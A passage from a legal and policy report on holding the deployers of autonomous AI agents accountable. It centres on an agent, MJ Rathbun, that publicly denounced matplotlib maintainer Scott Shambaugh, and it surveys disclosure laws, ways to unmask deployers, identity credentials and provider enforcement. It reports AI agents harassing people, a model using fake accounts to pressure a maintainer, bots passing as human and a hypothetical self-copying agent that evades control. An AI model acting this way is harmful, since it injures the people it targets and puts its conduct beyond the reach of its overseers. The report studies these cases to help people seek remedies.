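EFF objected to AB 410 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised. EFF argued that requiring labels on all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. American courts treat forcing people to speak much like forcing them to be silent. EFF pointed out that some chatbots deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, and that humans also write the code for more sophisticated ones.

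The committee's analysts replied that a language model's makers train it on an enormous amount of text but don't write its answers, which can surprise them. The analysts relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's output and any human's right to speak. They also argued that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules because they are less burdensome than bans, and that AB 410 would have let a bot talk about anything as long as it disclosed what it was.

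For an agent like MJ Rathbun, the analysts have the better argument. But they conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the bill would affect that person's free speech. A deployer who filled the persona file with their own opinions has the best claim that a compelled label interferes with their speech, but in a defamation case the same file would be evidence that the words were theirs. A deployer who claims to have had no part in the words has little speech of their own to protect.

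A duty to name the deployer would be much harder to defend in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to stay anonymous. A law requiring hobbyists to sign everything their agents post would have to overcome that precedent. American courts are more lenient about laws that require factual disclosures in advertising, which may partly explain why states have mostly legislated about commerce.

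### Other American states

Maine and New Jersey laws bind "any person" who uses a bot, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), so both can apply to a hobbyist. Maine's law covers trade or commerce with a consumer who might think the bot is human, and it doesn't require proof that the bot fooled anyone. New Jersey's covers selling or advertising merchandise or real estate. In Utah, a seller who uses generative AI must disclose it when a consumer asks.

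Suppose the astronomy forum's agent also sells second-hand telescopes. Its deployer would have to disclose that the agent was a bot when it dealt with a buyer in Maine who might otherwise think it was human, but not when it insulted a moderator there.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Many of the newer laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes requirements to repeat the AI disclosure every few hours. Connecticut and Washington also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when someone asks directly, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That rule would be useful on a forum, but these laws protect the chatbot's users, who don't include the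 target of a hostile post.

An Illinois bill mentions AI agents by name, but Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as covering only commercial dealings with consumers. No American state appears to require a label on a hobbyist's agent that merely insults a stranger.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and isn't limited to trade. Under its first paragraph, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design the system so that they know they are dealing with an AI. ("Provider" here means whoever supplies the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the model.)

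The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) apply these obligations to agents in paragraph 31. Agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The examples include social media bots and coding agents that can interact with people. A provider that can't predict where an agent will interact with people must design it to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

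The disclosure has to be plain. Under paragraph 38, it doesn't count if it appears only in documentation or uses a vague term such as "assistant", so the username TomWikiAssist wouldn't have been enough. Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice before the first contact is usually sufficient, but the agent must also disclose that it is an AI when asked. The Act makes an exception where it's obvious that an AI is involved, and paragraph 45 limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left". A matplotlib maintainer might well have had no doubt that MJ Rathbun was an AI, but someone who followed a link to its blog might have been unsure.

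The duty to name the person behind the agent would have helped Shambaugh most, but its legal basis is weak. The Commission bases this duty on the need for accountability when someone delegates authority to an agent. But paragraph 32 of the guidelines restates Article 50(1) as a duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, without mentioning whom it acts for. The Commission's separate Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also describes only the duty to disclose the AI. Under paragraph 5, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider fined for leaving out the name would have a decent argument that the Act never required it. Paragraph 31 also doesn't specify whether a pseudonym would do.

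### Who is the provider of a home-made agent?

The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use is broad. Paragraph 19 gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, so posting in public doesn't make an activity professional, though regularly earning money from it would. MJ Rathbun's deployer described the project as a social experiment and would probably be exempt.

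But paragraph 20 limits the exemption to deployers' duties, and the duty to disclose an interactive AI falls on providers. Paragraph 10 defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even for free. A private individual can therefore be a provider. For an agent built from OpenClaw and a rented model, several parties could be the provider.

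| Possible provider | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Its model writes the words | Article 50 doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models; the Commission only encourages their makers to help (paragraph 27) |
| OpenClaw's maker | A free licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50 (paragraph 23) | Makers of free components that aren't AI systems in themselves are exempt (paragraph 24), and OpenClaw can't write anything without a model |
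| The hobbyist | Joins the parts, writes the persona file and starts the agent; an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider (paragraph 11) | The examples in paragraph 11 are all companies or other organisations, and the hobbyist mostly configures other people's software |
| A firm that sells ready-made OpenClaw agents under its own brand | It supplies a finished system under its own name | Hardly any |

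It's possible that none of the first three has the duty, in which case nobody has to make the agent identify itself. That would be odd, because paragraph 31 plainly covers coding agents. OpenClaw's maker seems the best candidate, because its software is designed to run as an agent as soon as the user connects a model, and the maker could add a disclosure to every new installation. The maker would answer that the user chooses the model and can change the instructions afterwards. The Act's wording could also make the hobbyist the provider, but a regulator may hesitate to apply rules written for product makers to someone running an agent on an old computer at home.

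An agent that a model company sells as its own finished product raises no such problem, because that company is clearly the provider, so the rules work best for agents whose makers are easiest to find. The provider's location is a smaller obstacle. Under paragraph 10, the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. European readers are foreseeable when an agent comments on a project with users all over the world.

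### Is a blog post an interaction?

Paragraph 30 requires a direct, two-way exchange between the AI and a person. A direct exchange "typically involves real-time or near real-time interaction". An AI system's text doesn't count if another person passes it on.

MJ Rathbun's argument with Shambaugh on GitHub fits this description. The comments didn't have to arrive as quickly as chat messages, since the guidelines also treat emails from an agent as interactions. A blog post is a more doubtful case. Paragraph 30 allows for AI content that draws a human response, as the attack did, but a post that readers can't answer on the page is more like a newspaper column than a conversation. Under Article 50(1), the agent would probably have had to identify itself in the comment that linked to the attack, but not to a stranger who reached the blog from a search engine.

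Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Paragraph 63 applies this to the text that agents produce for people to read, and paragraph 68 exempts source code, so MJ Rathbun's denunciation would have needed a mark but its proposed change to matplotlib would not have. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers would need a detection tool to see the mark, and this duty also depends on finding a provider.

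Article 50(4) fits the attack better. It requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Paragraph 131 covers opinions, as well as scientific and cultural developments that people may debate. An essay on "gatekeeping in open source" could qualify, though a regulator might decide that a quarrel over one pull request was too small. The deployer can omit the label only if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under paragraphs 134 and 138, the review must include fact-checking, and the contact details of whoever is responsible should be public.

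A professional deployer must therefore either label such a post or check its facts and attach a name to it. Either would have helped Shambaugh, especially the fact-checking. A hobbyist has to do neither, because personal use is exempt.

Anyone who suspects a breach of Article 50 of the EU AI Act can complain to a national regulator, which can fine the offender up to €15 million, or more for some large companies. Fines must be proportionate, and none of the money goes to the person the agent harassed or misled. Under paragraph 16, sites that only host the text should preserve its labels, but the Act doesn't require them to.

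### China's labelling measures

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, impose duties on more parties. Companies that offer AI generation must put hidden labels in a file's metadata and, where the content could mislead people, visible labels on the content. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark posts as AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it through the platform's labelling function, so a hobbyist has a duty whether or not they count as a provider.

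The measures don't require the post to name the deployer. But other Chinese rules require platforms to verify their users' real identities, so the authorities could usually find the deployer even if the target couldn't. That makes it easier to hold deployers accountable, but it restricts anonymous speech in a way that American courts would be very unlikely to accept.

### What a label does to readers

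Telling readers that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

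The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the AI label and no label, which matters more for a disclosure law, was about a tenth of a point. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted it, so disbelief doesn't explain these results.

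These messages were calm and factual, on subjects where most people had no firm opinion. A personal accusation is very different. Gallegos and colleagues expected that a label might weaken messages more if they sounded more personal and human, which would include invented life stories.

Results on how disclosure affects trust are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a more recent experiment in which calling a text AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible it seemed. Both could be right if people think less of an author who uses AI but still believe the text. That would be bad for a target, because readers could dislike the agent and still believe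 its accusation.

Labels have a clearer effect on friendly messages. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* describes nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found AI-written support less empathetic when they believed an AI had written it.

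The little evidence available suggests that labeling an agent as an AI doesn't stop its insults from hurting. In an experiment by Zadro and colleagues, described in *Mobile Health Interventions*, people played a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. They felt angry and thought less of themselves even when they knew that a computer was following a script. In a study covered by Futurism, 40 people played a strategy game against a robot, and they played worse when it insulted them than when it encouraged them. That study didn't include a human opponent, so it can't show whether a person's insults would have been worse. Neither experiment involved a public attack that gave the target's real name, where much of the harm comes from what other readers believe.

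The matplotlib case suggests that labeling an agent as an AI has limited effect, because some readers took MJ Rathbun's side even though they could find out it was an AI.

Knowing that an account is a bot is still useful. A target can stop trying to reason with it and look for the deployer, and moderators can apply their rules for automated accounts. But if labels even sometimes lower trust, a deployer who wants their agent to be accepted has a reason to leave the label off. If the rule were weakly enforced, the deployers who followed it would mostly be the ones who were honest anyway.

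### The matplotlib agent under each rule

The table compares MJ Rathbun, which was open about being an AI, with an agent that passes as human while insulting someone. In both cases a hobbyist runs the agent and sells nothing. Article 50 didn't yet apply in February 2026, so the Article 50 rows show what would happen if the same agent posted today.

| Rule | Agent that passes as human | MJ Rathbun, open agent with a hidden deployer |
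|---|---|---|
| California's BOT Act | No breach, because no sale or election is involved | No breach, for the same reason, and no intent to mislead |
| AB 410, if it had passed | Breach | Probably no breach; the bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human |
| Maine and New Jersey | No duty outside commerce | No duty outside commerce |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Breach, if anyone counts as the provider | AI disclosure probably adequate on GitHub; the person behind the agent is missing |
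| EU, Article 50(4) | Hobbyist exempt | Hobbyist exempt |
| China's measures | The user must declare the post as AI-generated | The user must declare the post as AI-generated |

AB 410 would have closed the gap that lets an agent lie about being human, which matters a good deal on forums like the one in the Zurich experiment, but it would not have helped Shambaugh. The naming duty in paragraph 31 would have helped him if a court upheld it and a regulator could find a provider to enforce it against. Even then, a hobbyist's agent can give only the name the hobbyist typed in, and nobody checks that the name is real.

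## Can the target find the deployer and get a remedy?

Scott Shambaugh never publicly named MJ Rathbun's deployer. He wrote on The Shamblog that he had found a few clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He wasn't suing, so he didn't need to identify the deployer, but a target who wants damages needs a name and an address where a court can send papers.

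### From the post to a person

The target should first save a full copy of each page, with its address and the time, because an agent can rewrite its own post in seconds. The target should also ask an outside service, such as the Internet Archive, to store a copy. If the agent blogs through GitHub, its public files may include every earlier version of a post, each with a date and an email address from the agent's settings.

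Next, the target should report the post to the host and ask it to hide the post but keep its records of the account. American law doesn't usually require a company that isn't a party to a lawsuit to comply with such a request, so the target shouldn't wait long before suing. The complaint names "John Doe" as the defendant, and the target asks the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over information.

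The Delaware Supreme Court's *John Doe No. 1 v. Cahill* (2005) describes a typical way to trace an anonymous poster. In September 2004 someone calling themselves "Proud Citizen" wrote on a local blog that Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Smyrna, Delaware, was paranoid and showed "an obvious mental deterioration". Cahill and his wife sued. They got the posts' IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, from the blog's owner. The address belonged to Comcast, an internet provider, which could use the date and time to identify the customer who had been using it.

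Finding an agent's deployer often takes more steps, because the IP address may lead to a rented server instead of a home. The periods in the table are rough estimates, because companies set their own and change them.

| Who holds records | What they probably include | How long they probably last |
|---|---|---|
| Host platform | Sign-up email, login times, IP addresses, posts and edits | Posts until someone deletes them; login records often for months |
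| Internet or server company | The customer behind an IP address at a given time | Weeks to about a year |
| Email service | Recovery address or phone number, login records | Registration details for as long as the account exists |
| Payment company | Legal name, billing address, card | Usually years, because financial rules require it |
| Model provider | Account and billing details, prompts and answers | Billing details for years; prompts often for 30 days or less |
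| Deployer | Persona file, memory, transcripts | As long as the deployer likes, until a lawsuit looks likely |

The prompts are the most revealing records outside the deployer's own machine, and they tend to disappear first. A target usually identifies the model provider last, so it makes sense to ask all the likely providers at the start to preserve them. An American target may still not get the prompts from a provider. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, lets online services give a private litigant someone's account details but generally not the contents of their messages, and it's unsettled whether prompts count as contents. Once the target has found the deployer, a court can order the deployer to produce the transcripts.

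Switching between model providers, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did, does little to hide the deployer's name. The target needs a payment record from only one provider, and any provider that charged for its model presumably has one.

The provider still has to find the right customer, and a link to a blog post gives it nothing to search for. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The phrase then enters the agent's prompt, and the provider finds the account by searching its logs for that phrase within a narrow period. In tests this worked almost perfectly when the deployer wasn't trying to hide.

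The search can use any passage that is long and unusual enough, so Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request might have worked if the providers still had their logs. But under this proposal, only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request the search. The proposal also doesn't cover models that run on the deployer's own machine. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary detective work can solve individual cases, but worry that it won't keep up when agents cause thousands of them.

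### What an American court asks before it unmasks anyone

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American courts don't order a company to name a poster just because someone has sued. State courts differ on what else they require, but two early cases became the main reference points, according to *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018), an overview by the law firm Skadden.

The earlier one is *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3*, which the New Jersey Superior Court (2001) decided on appeal. Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board, including one who said it was changing its accounting to boost its earnings. The judges set out four steps:

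1. The plaintiff tries to notify the poster, including with a message on the same board, and allows time for an objection.
2. The plaintiff lists the exact statements at issue.
3. The plaintiff produces evidence for every element of the claim.
4. The court weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it hadn't shown that this poster's comments had harmed it. (The trial judge did let it seek the names of two others.)

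In Cahill's case, the trial judge had required little more than a good-faith reason to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was too easy, because people could sue merely to learn their critics' names and then take revenge. It kept the first and third of New Jersey's steps. The plaintiff must have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide a case without a trial because the facts aren't really in dispute. But a public figure doesn't have to prove actual malice at this stage, which is nearly impossible without knowing who the poster is.

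The Cahills lost. "Proud Citizen" had once spelled the councillor's name "Gahill". The trial judge had accepted that this might hint at a gay affair, but the higher court thought it was just as likely to be a typing error.

Other plaintiffs do obtain the poster's name. Church Law & Tax's *Victims of Alleged Defamation Can Compel Internet Service Provider* describes a New Jersey case in which leaders of a religious organisation passed the four-step test. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, the New Jersey Superior Court warned against exposing people who have said nothing unlawful, but also against letting anonymity become "an impenetrable shield".

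Shambaugh would have trouble with either test, because the passages he quotes from the attack are mostly opinion. New Jersey's test would also require evidence of harm. Fault might be less of an obstacle at this stage. He would eventually have to prove that the deployer was careless, but on Delaware's reasoning he could provide that evidence later, because how the deployer set up the agent is outside his control.

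GitHub is based in California, where courts also require evidence supporting the claim. Under a California statute, a target who sues in another state and subpoenas a California host may have to pay the anonymous person's legal fees if the subpoena fails for lack of such evidence.

Agents complicate parts of these tests. If a target posts the required notice where the agent posted, an agent that checks its mentions will probably read it before the deployer does, and may answer it without telling anyone. New Jersey's fourth step is also strange when the deployer denies any involvement in the words, because such a person has a weak claim to be an anonymous speaker. But a judge can't know at that point whether the denial is true, and would probably protect the deployer's name anyway.

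Contested cases are slow. Dendrite sued in May 2000 and lost its appeal in July 2001. The Cahills sued in November 2004. They lost but later traced the IP address to a computer in the house of Smyrna's mayor, whom "Proud Citizen" had praised. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the mayor said his stepdaughter was responsible, and the parties settled in June 2006, 19 months after the suit began.

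A subpoena that nobody opposes might take a month or two and cost, at a guess based on typical American legal fees, a few thousand dollars. A contested one with an appeal could easily cost tens of thousands. Delay can also end the case, because England and many American states allow only one year to sue for defamation. For the attack on Shambaugh, that deadline falls in February 2027. In some American courts, suing "John Doe" doesn't pause the deadline for suing the person the target later identifies.

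### England and the EU

A target in England would apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 case in which a patent owner made the customs authorities identify importers of an infringing chemical. The order requires disclosure from someone who got mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, perhaps innocently, and can identify the wrongdoer. The applicant must show a good arguable case that somebody committed a wrong, and must also show that they need the information to act on it. The court then considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

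That standard is easier to meet than Delaware's, but it still excludes trivial complaints. In 2007 the football club Sheffield Wednesday and its directors sought the identities of fans who had attacked them on a forum. The judge ordered disclosure for posts that made serious accusations but refused it for posts that were merely abusive or jokes. Most of what MJ Rathbun wrote looks more like the posts for which the judge refused disclosure.

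The applicant normally pays the host's costs, even after winning. American hosts may also ignore an English order. The target can ask an American federal court to collect the evidence for use in England, but that court may apply the First Amendment.

EU law has no single procedure for identifying an account holder. The Digital Services Act standardises what an order for information must contain, but the power to issue one comes from other laws, mostly national. In *Promusicae* (2008), a copyright case, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require countries to make internet companies name their customers for a civil lawsuit, but allows it if countries balance the competing interests fairly. In Germany, a court can order a platform to disclose an account's registration details if the content amounts to one of certain crimes, including insult and defamation. This rule may not cover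 a post the deployer knew nothing about, and the details may be an invented name and an email address.

A European country can't leave victims of serious abuse with no way to identify the person responsible. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a false sexual advertisement about a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law provided no way to make the internet provider identify the poster. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the boy's right to private life.

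### Credentials that name the deployer

Some researchers propose attaching a person's identity to the agent before it posts anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenID Connect, a standard many sites use to let people sign in with an account from another site.

The deployer first logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens, one of which identifies the deployer and another the agent. The deployer signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A site that trusts the identity provider can check that the signature is genuine, the tokens belong together and the permission is still valid. The scheme can also work for agents that people host themselves.

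If GitHub had required such tokens, it would have known which identity account authorised MJ Rathbun before the agent sent its first pull request. Shambaugh might still have seen only a username, but one subpoena could have replaced several. How much that subpoena revealed would depend on the identity account, which South and colleagues allow to be anything from an email address to a government-backed digital identity. An email address created just for the agent would reveal very little. The token's list of permitted tasks would also have been useful evidence, since permission to fix bugs and write a blog doesn't obviously include denouncing a maintainer. The list wouldn't have settled whether the deployer privately ordered the attack.

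But an agent can log in through an ordinary account and present no token. To stop that, a site would have to make everyone else prove they are human, including people who have good reasons to hide from an employer or a violent former partner. South and colleagues also warn that the identity provider could track an agent from site to site. They suggest giving each site a different pseudonym for the same person, which makes the system more complicated.

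A Chinese scheme tries to keep the deployer's name from the sites altogether. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work for organisations involved in the scheme, explains that the Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center, also a government agency, knows which pseudonym belongs to the agent but not whose pseudonym it is. A legal authority can get the name only by compelling both agencies to disclose what they know.

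This somewhat resembles American unmasking, except that a verified name always exists. He and colleagues concede that no mathematical barrier stops a state that controls both agencies from combining their records, so the scheme offers little reassurance to a Chinese dissident. They also note that the registered person may be a front for someone else. Still, they make a good case for having some route to a name, because people can watch an anonymous actor closely and still have no one to sue, as happened to Shambaugh, who had 59 hours of activity data.

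By late 2026, systems that tie an agent to a responsible person existed mainly inside companies. In June, China released seven national standards covering how agents identify themselves and work together (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*; Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). He and colleagues expected their identity system to open to the public between July and September.

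On 10 November the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, took on the Agent Name Service with backing from 11 organisations. The service links an agent to a web domain and lets others check the link, according to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, but its specifications are still drafts. Domain owners can often keep their names private, so a target might need another subpoena to learn who owns the domain.

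*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for credentials that show who authorised an agent and for what. According to an article in AI Frontiers, the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing. No large public forum appears to require a signed delegation from the agents that post there.

### What a judgment can repair

Removal is the easiest remedy once the target has found the deployer, who can delete a post in moments. American and English judges rarely order removal before a trial, for fear of suppressing something true. After a trial, courts in California and some other states can forbid the defendant to repeat the statements found defamatory. English courts can order a website to remove the statement and the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, which is the nearest thing to a forced correction. If an agent wrote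 the statement, the order should also cover the agent's saved notes.

Money is harder to get. Many hobbyists couldn't pay a large award, and American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, so a target can win and still end up poorer. Some household insurance covers libel, but rarely deliberate libel. In the United States, bankruptcy can wipe out a debt for careless defamation but not one for wilful and malicious injury, so a deployer who neglected an agent may escape payment more easily than one who ordered an attack.

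The Delaware Supreme Court thought victims of online defamation had another powerful remedy, because they could reply immediately on the same site, to the same readers. That was true of the Smyrna blog, but it is less true of a blog that an agent controls. Shambaugh had to reply on his own blog.

Copies of the attack can stay online after a court order against the deployer, because the order doesn't bind newspapers, archives or strangers who reposted it. American law generally lets search engines decide whether to keep showing a link. In the EU, people can ask a search engine to remove results that appear when someone searches for their name. The Court of Justice held in *TU and RE v Google* (2022) that the engine must do so if the person shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the person doesn't have to win a case against the publisher first. This is probably the most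 useful remedy for a European target who never finds the deployer, although it works much better against invented facts than against insults.

AI systems are harder to correct. A chatbot that looks things up may stop repeating an accusation once the page is gone. But if a company trained a model on the page, the model may retain some trace of the accusation until the company retrains the model or blocks answers about the person accused.

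### Agents that nobody owns

The agent MJ Rathbun had a deployer who was hiding. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) discusses agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or organisation. The deployer might die, set the agent free on purpose, or live in a country such as North Korea that other countries' courts can't reach. A shell company with no assets might formally control the agent. Or the agent might start other agents, which start more, until no one can trace the last back to the first.

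Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, also imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own cryptocurrency, but says nobody has yet documented one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says open models and multiple accounts could leave investigators without even the original prompts.

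One response is to make the agent itself a legal person. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) treats personhood as a practical tool for cases where existing law can't satisfactorily assign responsibility to a developer, operator or user.

Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thinks people who would make ownerless agents legal persons misunderstand how legal personhood works. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. But she argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no such human, so making it a person would provide "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

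Suing the agent itself seems unlikely to give a target of harassment a remedy. Even if Shambaugh could sue MJ Rathbun by name, nobody would come to court, there would be nothing to collect, and a judge couldn't jail the agent for ignoring an injunction.

Supporters of legal status for agents could try to give targets assets to claim or people to hold liable. Marginal Revolution considers making untethered agents hold a certain amount of capital. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. A digital certificate would link each of its official actions to those owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This keeps a human whom the law can locate, as Rajagopalan wants, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would offer limited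 liability as a reason to register an agent, but courts could set that protection aside and hold the people behind the agent liable.

These schemes suit agents that do business, because a bank or shop can refuse to deal with an unregistered one, but an agent that only insults people needs only a forum account.

Rajagopalan's proposal borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime and suspension. Suspension matters most to the target of an agent that is already ownerless, because it doesn't require a defendant. The agent still runs on someone's computer, and unless it has its own copy of a model, it sends its prompts to a provider that can refuse to answer them.

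## What can a provider's usage policy achieve?

A provider can cut off an abusive agent without a court order and without identifying the deployer. Its right to do so comes from its usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. These policies forbid much that the law allows. Shambaugh would probably lose a lawsuit over the words "his little fiefdom", because they are an opinion, but a provider that found the post could have suspended the deployer's account the same day.

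### What the policies forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old. Meta has a separate policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025.

| Policy | Harassment | Posing as a human | Agents | Sanctions |
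|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Bans using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" people | Bans fake personas and "bots that claim to be human" | Users answer for what their agents do | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Bans "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | Bans deceit and impersonation in general | No separate rule | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
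| Google, 17 December 2024 | Bans harassment, bullying and "the insulting of others" | Bans claiming, in order to deceive, that only a human made the content | No separate rule | Notices, then limits on AI products or the Google account |
| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | Bans harassment, bullying and defamatory content | Bans presenting the model's output as human-made | No separate rule | Loss of the licence |

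Google's harassment rule is the broadest. Nearly every hostile post insults somebody, so Google could decide that MJ Rathbun's post broke the rule without checking its facts. Anthropic also bans compiling a dossier on someone to harass them, which is close to what MJ Rathbun did to Shambaugh.

Anthropic is the most explicit about agents. It makes users responsible for "actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems", so a deployer can't avoid responsibility under the contract by claiming that the agent acted alone. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, including harassment campaigns across several platforms and using multiple accounts to evade detection.

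OpenAI's *Business Terms* also apply its usage policy to developers who connect their own software. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users "or anyone else". It could therefore act even if a deployer might argue that they only wanted bugs fixed and never used the model "for" harassment.

Anthropic also requires consumer-facing agents that talk to "external users" to disclose that they are AI, but this rule fits personal agents badly. It's unclear whether it covers a hobbyist's agent on an astronomy forum, because the astronomers aren't users of anything the hobbyist offers. The disclosure also doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model, so the target still won't know which company to complain to.

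Open-weight models often come with weaker rules or none. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers medical models that developers can adapt, and it also applies to modified copies, which it calls "Model Derivatives". But DeepSeek has released several of its models under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. Even where a licence forbids harassment, the provider can enforce it only by finding the deployer and suing.

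### How a company enforces its policy

Companies first try to train the model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training Claude on written principles and human feedback so that it recognises such requests even inside a role-play. Training works without anyone monitoring the model, and it still works in a downloaded model until someone retrains it. But it isn't reliable. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a GitHub maintainer, although Anthropic bans such accounts.

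Companies also give their models safety instructions on their own websites. Anthropic found in tests that claude.ai's instructions made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without instructions. An OpenClaw agent that connects through the API uses its own persona file instead of the website's instructions. This difference may partly explain the refusals Shambaugh reported from the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

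A second check comes from classifiers, separate models that read the traffic for particular kinds of violation. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, and they can block an answer before the customer receives it. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said it used a classifier to score text from shared ChatGPT conversations and other products for harms including harassment.

People may then review what the software has flagged. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the penalty depends partly on the severity of the violation and the user's record, and ranges from a warning to the loss of the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. A hobbyist who keeps their email and photographs there would fear that more than losing a chatbot.

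Outsiders can also report harmful outputs, to Anthropic by email and to OpenAI through a form. In the only public test of these routes, in September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about suicide and eating disorders. It then reported the 20 worst answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks and did not say which report it was answering.

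This involved a single user account more than a year ago, and OpenAI may have improved since. But CCDH was using the account that had received the content, and it was reporting content that a company would presumably treat as urgent. Someone targeted by an agent's blog post has no conversation to report and may complain to the wrong company.

### What the enforcement figures count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table combines Anthropic (2025), which covers the first half of that year, with the January and July updates (both Anthropic, 2026). The last column is the number of overturned bans divided by the number of appeals.

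| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
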